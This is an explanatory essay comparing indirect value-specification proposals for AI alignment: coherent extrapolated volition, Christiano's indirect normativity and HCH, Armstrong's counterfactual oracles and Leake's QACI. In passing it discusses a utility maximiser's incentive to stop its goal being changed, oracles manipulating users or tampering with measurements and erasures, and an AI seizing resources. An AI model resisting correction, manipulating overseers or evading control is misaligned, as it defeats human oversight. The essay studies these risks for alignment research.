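# QACI and formal alignment compared with coherent extrapolated volition, indirect normativity and HCH

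## Specifying values indirectly, and coherent extrapolated volition

Indirect specification of values is an approach to AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what is good for people. Designers define a procedure, usually some idealised form of human deliberation, and tell the AI to act on whatever conclusions that procedure would produce, rather than writing human values into the system themselves. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) described the best-known version, in which the AI acts on what humanity would agree on wanting if people knew more and had reflected longer. Paul Christiano and Stuart Armstrong later proposed schemes based on questions and answers. Tamsin Leake, at her organisation Orthogonal, has tried to write such a goal entirely in mathematics, in a proposal she calls the question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI). These proposals are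 mostly meant for an AI far more capable than its makers, which would achieve its goal even if they had chosen it badly.

### Why not write the values down

Much of this literature describes an AI as an agent that tries to maximize the expected value of a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. Direct specification means writing that function by hand. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) considers a programmer who wants an AI to promote happiness. No programming language has happiness as a primitive term, so to write the utility function the programmer has to define happiness, and then define the words in that definition, until only things a machine can compute remain.

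Even a programmer who managed this for happiness would have left out nearly everything else people care about. Yudkowsky imagines human values as a sum of terms U₁(x) + U₂(x) + …, one for each of the hundreds of drives in human psychology, though he grants that human minds do not really run on utility functions. A programmer who copies ten of the terms gets rough approximations of those, V₁ to V₁₀, and nothing for U₁₁ to U₂₄₅. If the list includes safety but not liberty, the AI takes away people's liberty to keep them safe. A weak system with such a goal might do little damage. A strong one searches a much wider range of outcomes, and it will give up any amount of a missing term for a small gain in one the goal includes.

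The programmers also cannot count on correcting the list afterwards. An agent that maximises a fixed utility function has a reason to stop anyone from changing it, because a changed function would lead to outcomes that score worse on the current one. Even a very capable AI that understood what its makers had meant would still pursue the goal they wrote.

The makers may also be wrong about what is good. *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, an article on the reference site Arbital, gives the example of the ancient Greeks, who would have told a superintelligence to optimise personal virtues, including a glorious death in battle. The values people would specify today might look no better to their descendants.

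Another Arbital article, *Indirect decision theory*, gives the alternative. Let U(w) be how good I would judge a possible world w to be after an idealised process of reflection. The AI should then take the action a that maximises the expected value of U(w), given that it does a. Nobody has to know what U is, because the AI can estimate it like any other unknown quantity and act on the estimate.

Bostrom calls this "indirect normativity". In chapter 13 of *Superintelligence*, he presents it as an answer to the difficulty that we may not know what we truly want or what is in our interest. The name predates the book, since *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012), which gives the idea a mathematical form, already credits the name to Bostrom. Yudkowsky's text described the idea eight years before Christiano's, when it did not yet have this name.

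A related idea is the long reflection, an extended period of deliberation about values before anyone does anything irreversible. Living people could carry it out themselves. If an AI instead works out where the deliberation would lead and acts on the answer, the long reflection becomes another way to specify values indirectly.

### What Yudkowsky proposed

The 2004 text begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls the choice of box A Fred's decision and says that Fred's *volition* is box B, because Fred would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. Someone who gives Fred box A does what he asked but doesn't help him.

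The extrapolation here is so short that nobody notices it. Yudkowsky then makes Fred a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers, and asks what code Fred would want a superintelligent AI to have. To answer, Fred would need years of education, answers to moral questions he cannot yet ask, and perhaps a better brain. Different educations would lead him to write different code. CEV is meant to cover this case too.

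Coherent extrapolated volition extrapolates what people would want under four conditions. The first is that they *knew more*, as in the example of the boxes. The second is that they *thought faster*, which Yudkowsky extends to include thinking better. For example, a man with an elaborate plan for reaching a banana would prefer a simple one after another week's thought.

The third condition, that they *were more the people they wished they were*, matters most morally. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people, but inspection of Fred's mind shows that he simply hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If he hated Steve less, he would be horrified at the plan. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the killing out of Fred's volition.

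The last condition is that people *had grown up farther together*. People form their values in the company of others, and Yudkowsky does not want to extrapolate the person someone would become alone in a padded cell.

Three quantities describe how far such a result deserves trust. Yudkowsky calls them ad hoc and expects better theory to replace them.

- **Spread** is unpredictability: the extrapolation leads to several different wishes, each with a real chance.
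- **Muddle** is self-contradiction. Someone who would reject a banana if given one, and complain if not, has a muddled wish about bananas.
- **Distance** measures how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. At short distance they would readily agree. At medium distance they would need long education and argument first. At long distance they would find the result incomprehensible.

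The text then moves from individuals to humanity. The AI is to act where extrapolated wishes *cohere*, which means that many people strongly agree, their wishes are neither muddled nor spread out, and there is no strong disagreement on the other side. Strength and clarity matter as well as numbers, so a strong, clear preference in 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one in 60%. Preventing something also takes less agreement than bringing it about. Suppose our distant future selves would probably attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons nobody can now understand. That is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake today, but a fairly good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes that exist. If spread and muddle are too great, the AI leaves the question pending, calls a programmer or shuts down rather than guessing.

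Acting only on agreement is also meant to give people who disagree about values less reason to fight over who programs the AI. Yudkowsky has since illustrated this with two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron. Each would object to an AI with the other's figure built in, and neither would be satisfied with a figure halfway between. Both could accept an AI that weighs the evidence starting from a simplicity prior, a probability distribution that gives more weight to hypotheses that shorter programs can describe. They can agree on this method even though they expect it to produce different answers.

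The 2004 text makes the same point with a story about devout al-Qaeda programmers and an atheist, who each ask what advice to give the other. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) retells the story so that the two sides discover they share a single extrapolated volition. In the original, they agree only on a procedure, which the al-Qaeda programmers still expect to end in the triumph of Islam.

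Finally, Yudkowsky calls CEV an *initial dynamic*, a starting process whose first task is to determine what should replace it. Humanity's extrapolated wish might be for a different AI, a constitution, or no such system at all. To keep such changes possible, he starts from all of humanity together instead of granting each person their own extrapolated wish. A collective process can decide to hand power to individuals, but one that begins with separate individuals has no way to revise the rules that govern how they interact, so any mistake in those rules would be permanent.

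### Whether the wishes would agree, and on what

The most common objection is that human wishes may never converge, however far they are extrapolated. *Positive Alignment* (2026) does not assume that human flourishing has a coherent endpoint and aims at multiple goals instead. *A theory of appropriateness* goes further, rejecting the idea that humanity shares a hidden goal and arguing that people have the particular morality of their own culture.

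Yudkowsky replies that he uses "coherent" to name the part of the extrapolation on which the AI should act, not to predict that everything will cohere. Where extrapolated wishes diverge, the AI should keep acceptable options open and leave the choice to people. *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2017) likewise calls it a mistake to think that CEV needs everyone to agree on everything. The original text also allows for the possibility that humanity wants nothing in the relevant sense. In that case the programmers may try extrapolating somewhat further, or in a different order, but if they still find nothing, they must let the attempt fail.

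Yudkowsky expects extrapolated people to agree more than people do now, because many disputes rest on factual errors or on impulses that the disputants would rather not have. He suggests that hatreds between groups cancel each other out, while the wishes of people who love everyone add up. He supports this hope with an analogy but offers no evidence for it. His reply answers the charge that CEV presupposes agreement, but it leaves open how much agreement would remain to act on, and whether two reasonable ways of extrapolating would produce the same agreement. He acknowledges that different starting definitions might lead to different outcomes, and says he could accept any of them that made a good place to live.

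People might also agree on something terrible. Yudkowsky considers a humanity in which 80% are selfish even after extrapolation and vote to let anyone create and torture sentient beings on their own computers. He says this "is a real possibility" under CEV as he construes it. *Position* (2026) objects to CEV on these grounds, because CEV has no standard beyond what humanity would want. If idealised humanity approved of some benevolent deception, a CEV agent would deceive. The paper proposes minimum constraints, including honesty, that no extrapolated wish can override. Yudkowsky had considered and rejected a built-in bill of rights because he expected that if he wrote ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. He allows at most a "Last Judge", a person who looks at the predicted outcome and can only say yes or no.

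The method used to combine people's wishes can itself cause harm. Yudkowsky had pointed to Bostrom's "parliamentary model", in which delegates for different views bargain, as a way to let minorities spend their influence on what they care about most. Thomas Cederborg noticed a flaw in the original version, where a randomly chosen delegate becomes dictator if the delegates fail to agree. Suppose 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and that heaven is worth 1 and hell −100. For the other 99%, the lottery is then worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, which is worse than an outcome worth 0. They would do better to hand over the entire future in return for a promise of no hell. In 2023 Yudkowsky accepted this as sufficient reason not to bargain from a random-dictator baseline.

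### Flint's objection

Alex Flint criticizes an earlier step in CEV, the assumption that some transformation makes a person wiser. He argues that CEV has no theory of what can become wiser. His example is a robot vacuum cleaner with an explicit goal and a map of the house. If it had a map of the whole Earth and a faster planner, it would vacuum more floors, but it would never come to see its goal differently, as someone who had spent a life conforming to local custom might. CEV does not identify what in humans makes that kind of change possible.

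The gap reappears at each step of an implementation. A table of word frequencies from someone's tweets is a model of that person, but it is clearly too simple to be extrapolated into a wiser person, and nobody can say how detailed a model has to be. An AI could consult either what the extrapolated person desires or what they dream about, and CEV gives no principle for choosing the desires. If the designers believed in astrology and adjusted the simulated world until its events matched astrological predictions, a person who matured in that world would believe in astrology too.

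One response is to build a more modest AI first, one that carries out what its instructors mean, and tell it to implement CEV. Flint answers that this AI would search their minds for the meaning of the instruction and find nothing definite there. The 2004 text contains a better reply, which is that the first dynamic need only be satisfactory, since it can improve itself. But Yudkowsky also says that the first dynamic must work well enough to answer extremely complex questions, and a designer without the theory Flint asks for cannot tell whether it does. A Last Judge would catch an obvious disaster, but Flint worries about a result that looks strange when nobody can tell whether it is wise or mistaken.

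### What Yudkowsky withdrew

Yudkowsky declared his account of CEV "already obsolete" after two days, but he retracted only a narrow part of it. He had conflated CEV as a first step that asks what humanity wants with CEV as a lasting arrangement for people to live under, a "Nice Place to Live". The rules about coherence and influence, which set a higher bar for action than for prevention, now seemed to him to belong to the lasting arrangement. If they were built into the first step, they could make it too hard for humanity to replace the programmers' design with a better one, though they might still appear there if they did not have that effect. He kept the extrapolation and the plan to put the question to all of humanity, but added that he might scrap the whole idea in 2005.

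Yudkowsky's later writing defends CEV as the right aim for an AI that its makers can reliably point at very complicated targets, but he says no one's first attempt will be such an AI. He thinks the first should do a limited task that removes the immediate danger, and that its makers might agree on CEV for the second. More recently he has called CEV a luxury target for which there is no room.

### What CEV leaves undefined

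In *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, Bostrom (2014) judged that CEV might well turn out favourably but was "currently far beyond our ability to code". The 2004 text describes the AI taking a reading of Fred's brain, doing "something complicated" and producing his volition, but warns that it "doesn't say how to do it".

CEV lacks mathematical definitions of the people, the extrapolation and the output, which is a more basic gap than the lack of an efficient program. The text starts from the billions of humans now alive but does not specify how an AI would find a human being in a physical description of the world. It gives the four conditions in ordinary English and defines no function that takes a person as they are and returns the person who knew more. It also leaves open what form the output takes, which might be a wish, a vote or a piece of code, and where the AI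 should read it. QACI is an attempt to supply these definitions.

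## Asking a human who is simulated or absent: indirect normativity, HCH and counterfactual oracles

In 2012 Christiano published an AI goal that offers a definition for each thing CEV leaves undefined. In 2016 he described HCH, in which many copies of a person each do a small part of the thinking. Armstrong's counterfactual oracle answers questions about a future in which no one has read its answer, and it does this without simulating anyone.

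### A person defined by recordings

Christiano's construction begins with a volunteer in a closed room, or box. Researchers record what the volunteer perceives and does, and collect neuroimaging data. The definition then specifies a search through all possible programs for one that explains the recordings. Many programs would fit, including some that match the recordings perfectly but then behave unlike any person, so Christiano uses a simplicity prior to favour the shortest. The result, H, is a model of how the volunteer would respond to new experiences. Nobody could finish this search, but the definition only has to specify its result.

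The simplest explanation of someone's behaviour may not be a model of that person, though. Christiano had already pointed out in *Hazards for formal specifications* (2011) that if the universe is deterministic and has a short description, the best specification of human behaviour will mostly consist of that description. Such a specification would be useless here, because Christiano needs a model of the person that he can move into a different environment.

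He was less worried that a slightly faulty model of a mind would be worthless. In a later discussion, *What is paul-boxing?*, he argues that the fragility of minds makes a person easier to specify, because a model with a small fault soon makes a bad prediction and observation rules it out. He adds that the box was never really necessary and that other methods have mostly superseded it.

Christiano thinks the other half of the proposal, which he calls "explicit" extrapolation, is probably more important. It places the person in a favourable environment and observes what they do there. The person can actually learn more in that environment, so nobody has to define what it would mean for them to have known more, as CEV requires.

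### What the person does there

The environment, T, is a computer with unlimited computing power. H works at its terminal and can run programs of any length. T is easy to define, since it could be a Turing machine with an input tape or a formal specification of Python with unlimited memory.

Christiano expects the person to first create a very pleasant place to work and some companions. These might be copies of the person, emulations of other people, or people reconstructed from simulations of worlds like Earth. Together they would work out what ought to be done, taking as long as they needed, and then output a single number.

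The AI tries to maximize that number, U. U is the result of one fixed calculation and takes no description of the world as an input, although some early readers assumed that the simulated people hand over a utility function. The AI's actions can still matter, because the people in T can simulate our universe, find the AI in it and choose their number according to what it does. Suppose they output 1 if the AI cures diseases and 0 if it kills everyone. An AI that understands this will expect U to be 1 if it chooses the cures.

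For this to work, the AI has to treat its own choice as settling the result of any calculation that contains a simulation of it. Christiano had in mind updateless decision theory, which picks the policy that does best across all the places where that policy is computed. One commenter on *Formalizing value extrapolation*, his announcement of the proposal on the forum LessWrong, compares the arrangement to a trade. The AI controls our world but cares only about a number in a hypothetical world. The people in that world care about ours but cannot affect it, so they use the number to reward the AI for looking after our world.

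### Objections to the 2012 goal

The AI could not calculate U, but Christiano thinks it could estimate U well enough. We can tell that U would be low if the AI tortured people, and an AI that reasons as well as we do should be able to tell too.

A commenter tests this by replacing the neuroimaging data with a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the data that nobody can feasibly reverse. The definition then begins with a brute-force search that recovers the data from the hash. It still picks out the same person, and we can still say that torture is probably bad according to U, but the AI can no longer learn this from the definition. Christiano answers that the AI could notice how well humans predict one another and use their models, or ask them. The commenter doubts that it could ask about torture when nobody knows how to define torture formally.

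This is not necessarily fatal, because the example assumes an AI that starts out knowing almost nothing about people, while current language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing. But the example does show that a definition can be exactly right and still give no guidance to an agent with limited computing power.

Until the AI has worked out roughly what U rewards, it also has no moral guidance, and it might consume the world for computing power to find out. Another participant replies that an AI clever enough to see that U gives it a reason to take over the world could also see that it should do so without destroying anything. This participant is more worried that, with realistic computing power, the AI would never manage to do anything.

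Other objections concern the person in T, who begins alone with unlimited power. They might keep putting off the work in favour of artificial pleasures. They would also have to keep their values from drifting while they built a whole society, which one commenter thinks is far too hard for one person. A programming mistake could also create an endless loop that hangs the terminal forever. Christiano suggests stopping ordinary programs after, say, a million years of running time. But the person must eventually be able to run programs for any length of time, so no time limit can protect them completely.

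The person's loyalties might also change. Christiano concedes that discovering he was in a hypothetical situation would change his views on the moral importance of hypothetical people. Another commenter points out that if human values are partly selfish, the simulated people might have the AI serve them instead of the humans outside.

The AI might also influence the simulated people if they reason about what it would do, leading them to choose a goal that is easy to satisfy. The reply in the discussion is that the initial program should accept no input from the AI, and that its inhabitants should not simulate the AI until they know how to do so safely. But they have to study it at some point if the number they output is to depend on what it does. The proposal leaves much of the safety problem to them, on the assumption that they have more time and better computers than we do.

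Christiano does not consider the proposal an adequate solution to controlling AI, and he told LessWrong readers that they would not want to run an AI with these values. He claims only that, to his knowledge, it was the first precise goal to meet a "not terrible" bar, meaning that it does not obviously lead to terrible consequences when an AI pursues it without caveats or restrictions. He also hoped that precision would let people state their objections more concretely, and it did, since nobody could have raised the objections about the hash and the endless loop against CEV.

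### From judging worlds to judging actions

Christiano later required less of the idealised deliberation. *Indirect decision theory* first defines the value of a possible world, then defines U′(*a*) as how good Christiano would judge an action *a* to be after idealised reflection. The AI takes the action with the highest expected U′. Its designers no longer need to decide how it should reason about the consequences of its choices, because the reflection covers that too.

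The person reflecting must now understand what each action would lead to, but Christiano does not think this is a demanding requirement. The person needs to be only as wise as the AI they guide, since a consequence that the AI cannot anticipate could not have affected its choice. He would require much more of a process that received control of the entire future.

### HCH

HCH is Christiano's candidate for a precise definition of "a human's enlightened judgment". Christiano (2018), in *Humans Consulting HCH*, a text he first posted in January 2016, imagines a man called Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers any question Q by perfectly imitating how Hugh would answer Q *if he had the machine*. The imitated Hugh can therefore consult another imitated Hugh, who can consult another, and so on. In short:

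HCH(Q) = Hugh's answer to Q when he can put questions to HCH.

Suppose someone asks Hugh whether a town should repair its old bridge or replace it. He asks the machine what each option would cost over fifty years, and how likely a repaired bridge is to fail. Each question goes to a separate copy of Hugh. The copy with the cost question asks what similar repairs have cost and how soon repaired bridges need work again. Two more copies search the records to answer these questions. The copy that asked them combines the answers into a cost estimate, and the original Hugh weighs that estimate against the risk of failure. He never sees the records, and the copies who read them don't need to know that anyone is deciding about a bridge.

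If every copy asks two questions and works for an hour, a tree with two levels below Hugh takes seven hours of work. With twenty levels, it takes about 2.1 million hours, or roughly 240 years without a break, although no copy works for more than an hour.

One reader objected that the definition may have many solutions, some of them strange. If Hugh passes every question to the machine unchanged and repeats whatever comes back, both "yes" and "no" satisfy the definition. Cutting the tree off at a fixed depth removes the ambiguity because the copies at the bottom have no machine and must answer for themselves, but it doesn't ensure that their answers are good.

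The version described so far, known as weak HCH, sends every question to a fresh copy, which returns one answer. *Strong* HCH lets Hugh hold a longer conversation with the same copy. It also lets messages contain pointers to other copies, which the recipient can then question. If the cost estimate looked odd, the original Hugh could follow a pointer to the copy who read the repair records and ask what was in them. In weak HCH, he couldn't ask that copy about anything it had left out of its answer.

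### Approximating HCH with a real system

Nobody can build an infinite tree of perfect imitations. Iterated amplification and distillation is Christiano's plan for training an AI to approximate one:

1. A human trains a weak AI, A₀, to answer questions.
2. The human answers harder questions with several copies of A₀ as assistants. This step is amplification.
3. The trainers teach a new AI, A₁, to give the same answers directly, without the human or the assistants. This step is distillation.
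4. The human works with copies of A₁, and the process repeats.

If every distillation were perfect, each round would add a level to the tree and bring the AI closer to HCH. The human would also always have assistants about as capable as the AI in training, so the human could keep supervising it after it surpassed any unaided person.

Distillation is imperfect in practice, so Christiano defines versions of HCH built on actual systems. For a prediction algorithm P, he defines HCHᴾ as P's prediction of what a human would say after consulting HCHᴾ. This differs from using P to predict ideal HCH, because the human in HCHᴾ consults P's imperfect predictions at every level. Christiano expects HCHᴾ to predict worse, but it is easier to build.

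No such system can be more capable than the algorithm it is built on, and Christiano says he does not know whether it could be equally capable. He suspects that HCHᴾ would be less capable, but a version that uses reinforcement learning to maximise the human's evaluation of its answers would probably be as capable as the underlying algorithm.

The plan also depends on each round preserving alignment, and critics doubt that "preserving alignment" has a clear meaning. A system may serve people well in some circumstances and at some levels of power but not others, just as a spam filter that works well may not be fit to run a government. If so, a more capable successor can copy everything its predecessor did and still behave badly once it can do more.

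### Whether thinking can be divided

The most serious objection to HCH is that some thinking cannot be divided into short pieces. After years on a problem, a mathematician may have a sense of which approaches are promising but be unable to write it down. Each copy in HCH thinks only briefly, and weak HCH keeps only what fits into a question or an answer. Supporters hope that many short efforts can achieve what one long effort would, but they acknowledge that this isn't guaranteed.

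Large human organisations have trouble dividing up work too. Supporters of HCH blame much of this on employees wanting different things, a problem that copies of one well-meaning person would mostly not have. They add that the tree provides unlimited labour. But more labour doesn't help much if the person at the top cannot tell which contributions are good, just as a manager who knows no chemistry can hire a hundred chemists and still not know which one to believe.

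Mistakes can also accumulate. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of error and any error spoils the final answer. With two questions per copy, a tree with six levels below Hugh contains 127 copies, and it gets everything right only about 28% of the time. Asking three copies each question and taking the majority answer cuts the error rate per question to about 0.03%, which raises the tree's success rate to 96%. This calculation assumes the errors are independent, but copies of Hugh share his blind spots, so an argument that fools one will probably fool all three.

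Christiano does not claim to have solved this. He says that the more guarded the human is, the less the system can do, but the more likely it is to reflect the human's interests. He leaves open whether a prudent human can have both caution and ability. He argued for HCH because it was the most precise definition of good human judgment he had, but a precise definition can still describe poor judgment.

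### An oracle that nobody reads

An oracle is an AI that can only answer questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, warn that this restriction is not enough to make it safe, because most oracles would have an incentive to manipulate their users through their answers. They want a design that stays safe under pessimistic assumptions about the oracle and still gives it an incentive to be helpful.

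Their counterfactual oracle chooses its answer as if it expected nobody ever to read it. After it answers, a random process sometimes triggers an *erasure event*, E, which destroys the answer before anyone sees it. An automatic system then waits to see what happens and scores the answer. If there is no erasure, people read the answer and the oracle gets nothing. For an answer *a* and an outcome *w*, the reward is

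R(a, w) = I_E × S(a, w),

where S is the score for accuracy and I_E is 1 if the erasure happened and 0 if it did not.

Suppose an oracle has to forecast where a share index, now at 100, will end the month. If nobody reads the forecast, the index will end near 100, with a standard deviation of 5. If people read a forecast of 60, they will panic and sell until the index is exactly 60. The oracle's score is 1 − ((a − w)/100)², where a is the forecast and w is the index at the end of the month, so a perfect forecast earns 1.

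An ordinary oracle, rewarded when people read its answers, gets the full reward of 1 for forecasting 60, which causes the crash. It gets only about 0.9975 for forecasting 100, even if that forecast leaves the market undisturbed.

Now suppose the forecast is erased in 1% of episodes, and the oracle is rewarded only in those. Nobody panics in an erased episode, so a forecast of 100 scores about 0.9975, while a forecast of 60 scores 0.8375.

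| Forecast | Ordinary oracle | Counterfactual oracle |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9975 | 0.01 × 0.9975 = 0.009975 |
| 60 | 1 | 0.01 × 0.8375 = 0.008375 |

The crash still happens if people read the forecast of 60, but the oracle gains nothing from it. The low erasure rate shrinks both rewards by the same factor, so it does not change which is larger. The oracle must answer before it knows whether an erasure will occur, so people also get the honest forecast in the other 99% of cases.

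That forecast describes a world in which nobody read it, so it may not match the world its readers live in. This is an advantage for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that will turn out false because someone acted on them.

### Where the erasure design can fail

The incentive depends on reliable erasure. If anybody sees an answer that the system has marked as erased, the oracle can again increase its reward by influencing its readers. The same is true if it can tamper with the instruments that measure the outcome. It must also have no influence over when erasures happen, since it is rewarded only then.

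The oracle must also maximize its reward on the current question only. An oracle that maximized reward over many questions could use the answers people read to persuade them to ask easier questions next time or to raise the erasure rate. Using several oracles causes a similar problem. If one oracle's forecast of a market crash is erased but another's is published, the published forecast may still cause the crash, and the first oracle gets its reward. To prevent this, the operators would have to erase all the related answers together.

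Real erasures mean that people must sometimes do without an answer they need. They also make learning slow, because at a 1% erasure rate, an oracle that answers one question a day gets a score about once every hundred days. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a variant in which the erasures happen only in the world model that the AI uses for planning. Users can then read every answer, but they depend on that model to correctly describe a world in which nobody read the answer.

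Armstrong and O'Rourke also propose a low-bandwidth oracle, which limits how much information an answer can carry. An oracle that picks one of sixteen listed options conveys only four bits, too little for a persuasive message. But someone must write the list, so this design cannot supply an idea that nobody has thought of.

Neither oracle can directly answer the question of what people ought to value, because no automatic system could score the answer. A counterfactual oracle could instead predict what a group of researchers would write after spending a year on the question. In an erased episode, the researchers would do the work without seeing the prediction, and the automatic system would compare the two texts. The prediction can therefore be scored, but it can only cover deliberation that real people could finish in the time allowed, a limit that Christiano's simulated person doesn't have.

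## Formal alignment and how QACI works

Armstrong's oracle can predict the result of a year's research only if people sometimes spend a year doing it. Leake's QACI (pronounced "quashy") also relies on a real person with limited time, but the AI only has to estimate what that person would have written. Nobody has to write it, so the person can have as many imagined weeks as the work needs. QACI is part of a wider programme that Leake calls formal alignment.

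### A goal written in mathematics

In early 2023 Leake divided formal alignment into writing, entirely in mathematics, a goal that leads to good outcomes if an AI pursues it, and building an AI that pursues it. That April she announced Orthogonal, a non-profit based in Europe, to work on this plan. Orthogonal named QACI as its best candidate for the goal.

Leake insists on mathematical definitions because an informal one lets a superintelligence choose whichever interpretation makes its task easiest. Formal definitions are the only ones she knows of that keep their meaning regardless of what kind of AI reads them.

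Leake's main argument concerns goals that are *eventually aligned*, meaning that above some level of capability, pursuing them always produces good outcomes. She argues that whether a mathematical goal is eventually aligned is an objective matter, and that in the limit it does not depend on which system pursues the goal. If a goal is eventually aligned, a sudden jump in abilities cannot make it fail for an AI already above that level.

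This argument about the limit offers no protection below the threshold, and it doesn't establish how high the threshold is. Every AI has to pass through the lower levels of capability first, and it might destroy everything of value before it is clever enough to see that its goal forbids this. Christiano's readers had a similar fear about an AI still working out what U rewards. Leake calls good behaviour at every level *continuous alignment* and admits that her proposal doesn't yet ensure it. She suggests controlling the order in which the AI acquires its abilities, but doesn't explain how.

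### Other formal goals

A formal goal needs exact mathematical definitions of the concepts it uses, which Leake calls *true names*. Her survey describes four proposals besides QACI:

- June Ku's metaethical AI tries to describe ethics directly. It needs a definition of when a physical brain has a belief or a value, and Ku looks for one in the decision algorithm that matches the brain's causal structure and best compresses its behaviour.
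- The universal alignment test, by a researcher who writes as plex, presents the AI with the hypothesis that it lives in a simulation, in a way meant to encourage it to align itself. It needs definitions of a parent universe and of control over resources, and a way to compare those resources with what the AI could reach in its own future.
- Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA has the AI pursue the values of the human who came before it and launched it. It needs definitions of causality, agency and the AI's predecessor. Leake notes that Kosoy did not design it as a formal goal, though it might serve as one.
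- Leake's own insulated goal-programs give an AI the sole aim of running a particular program, which people design so that good worlds eventually appear inside it. The only true name this needs is that of running a program forwards.

QACI grew out of PreDCA and the goal-programs. Leake accepted that an AI with a goal-program would turn the physical world into computing hardware, so human values would survive only inside the program. In return, the AI would have no reason to alter what happened inside the program, and simulated researchers could work there for as long as they liked. QACI keeps this protected deliberation, but the people deliberating decide what the AI should do in the physical world.

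In PreDCA (Precursor Detection, Classification, and Assistance), the AI locates itself in the universe, looks for an agent with a large causal influence on it, checks that this agent is the intended human, and maximises the utility function it extrapolates for them. Leake explains in *an Evangelion dialogue explaining the QACI alignment plan* (Leake, 2023) that she kept the idea of referring to a person in the AI's past, whom the AI can no longer influence. But she worried that the search for an agent might settle on a nearby fly or the process of evolution, so she chose to search for a file instead.

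### A file, a person and a delay

The physical part of QACI is simple:

1. A computer generates a very large random file, the *question*, and puts it in front of a chosen person.
2. The person has a fixed time to read it and write an answer file. Leake first proposed a day and later about a week.
3. Only after this does the AI start. Its goal depends on what the person *would have* answered if the question file had contained something else.

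In reality the file contains noise, so the person has nothing to answer, but QACI depends on how they would have reacted to a message. If the file had opened with a request to return a good scoring of actions, the person would have seen that it was not noise, realised that they were in the counterfactual case, and spent the week on the request. The designers write that first request, so the AI cannot choose a wording that manipulates the person.

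Leake thinks you could have explained this idea before the industrial revolution as magic that lets you send a message to your past self at one fixed moment. The hard part is stating in pure mathematics which person and which moment the goal refers to. QACI defines a *blob*, a long string of bits on a real computer, instead of defining a person. The person enters the definition as whatever turns the question blob into the answer blob.

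### How to point at a file

Leake worked out the details with Julia Persson, a colleague at Orthogonal. In *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal*, they treat a universe as a computation that starts in an initial state and passes through a series of *world-states*. They run these computations on a universal quantum Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any quantum algorithm. At least one of its possible inputs produces our physics, so the designers don't need to know the true laws.

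A function called Loc then searches for a blob in a world-state by trying pairs of programs. Program *f* splits a world-state into the blob and a remainder, τ, which holds everything else. Program *g* combines a blob and a remainder into a world-state. If *g* replaces the original blob with any other of the same length, *f* must recover the new blob and the same remainder.

Take a world that consists of eight bits, 01101001, and look for the blob 101. It sits at bits 3 to 5, so

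f(01101001) = (101, 01001).

To insert 010 in its place, *g* computes

g(010, 01001) = 01010001.

In QACI, 101 would be the random file, 010 the message, and 01010001 the world in which the person received that message.

But other pairs of programs pass the same tests. One pair reads bits 1 to 3, which are 011, and flips the first two to get 101. To insert 010, its *g* flips the first two bits and writes the result, 100, at the start of the world, which gives 10001001. This changes a part of the world that has nothing to do with the file.

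A simplicity prior can give the false pair little weight, but only if the blob is long. The false pair has to list which bits to flip, and for three bits that list is very short. For a billion random bits, the list would usually take about a billion bits of program, and each extra bit cuts the pair's weight by at least half. A true description of the blob's location in our universe may also be long, but it hardly grows with the size of the blob. The blob therefore has to contain much more information than a description of its location. Length also rules out chance matches, since a given three-bit string appears at about one position in eight in random data.

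A real question blob would be larger than 256 MiB, because each answer includes a signature of 2³¹ bits (256 MiB) and Leake and Persson require the question and answer to have the same length. They say that if this is not enough, something is fundamentally wrong with the scheme.

### How Loc weighs the candidates

Loc gives each way of inserting blobs a weight. If γ(b′) is the world-state with blob b′ inserted, the formula amounts to

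weight of γ = Σ K(f, g) × δ(ω) × average over b′ of [P(ω, γ(b′)) / (R_f + R_g)].

The sum runs over the program pairs and world-states ω that give γ. K(f, g) is the joint simplicity of the two programs, so information that both use counts only once. P measures how much of their past the original and altered worlds share, which favours insertions that change the file without changing history. R_f and R_g are the programs' running times, so slow programs count for less.

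The remaining factor, δ(ω), gives later world-states less weight. For each pair of programs, Loc keeps only the matching world-states where δ is highest. Leake wants the earliest match because an AI built later, by us or by anyone else, could fill its surroundings with forged blobs.

The weight of a computation step is proportional to 1/(n + 1)², where n is the number of steps so far. Leake rejects halving the weight at every step because that would make a world-state exponentially less likely the longer its universe had been running. When a character in the dialogue asks why the exponent should be 2, the answer is "at some point you just have to pick something".

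The weights typically add up to much less than 1. Their total measures how easy the blob is to find, so a universe where it is hard to find contributes less to the final result.

### Signed answers

The answer is harder to locate than the question because the designers have a copy of only the question. QACI therefore weights every possible answer text π by how easily Loc finds it in the future of the world where the person received the message q′. This weighting alone would favour trivial answers, such as a file full of zeros, which is easy to find almost anywhere.

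The person therefore has to sign the answer. Leake and Persson define the signed blob as

Sign(π, q′) = ExpensiveHash(π ∥ q′) ∥ π,

where ∥ joins two strings end to end. The hash depends on both the answer and the question. One reader of the post could not see any purpose for cryptography here. It makes even a short answer look like a long random string that is unlikely to exist unless someone deliberately produced it in reply to that question.

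This works only if *f* and *g* cannot compute the hash. Otherwise, they could produce a valid signature for any answer and "find" it anywhere. ExpensiveHash must therefore be too hard for those programs and the AI to compute, even with very clever shortcuts, but still feasible for people. Leake and Persson suggest a function that needs a quantum computer, with the AI confined to classical ones, but do not supply such a function.

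### From answers to a score

Two more blobs, called observations, help identify our world. The designers make the early observation before they generate the question, and the late one after the question but before they launch the AI. Each might contain a dump of Wikipedia and other large parts of the internet, a copy of a language model, the AI's own code and a full explanation of QACI. The formula locates the question in the future of the early observation and requires the late observation to come after the question.

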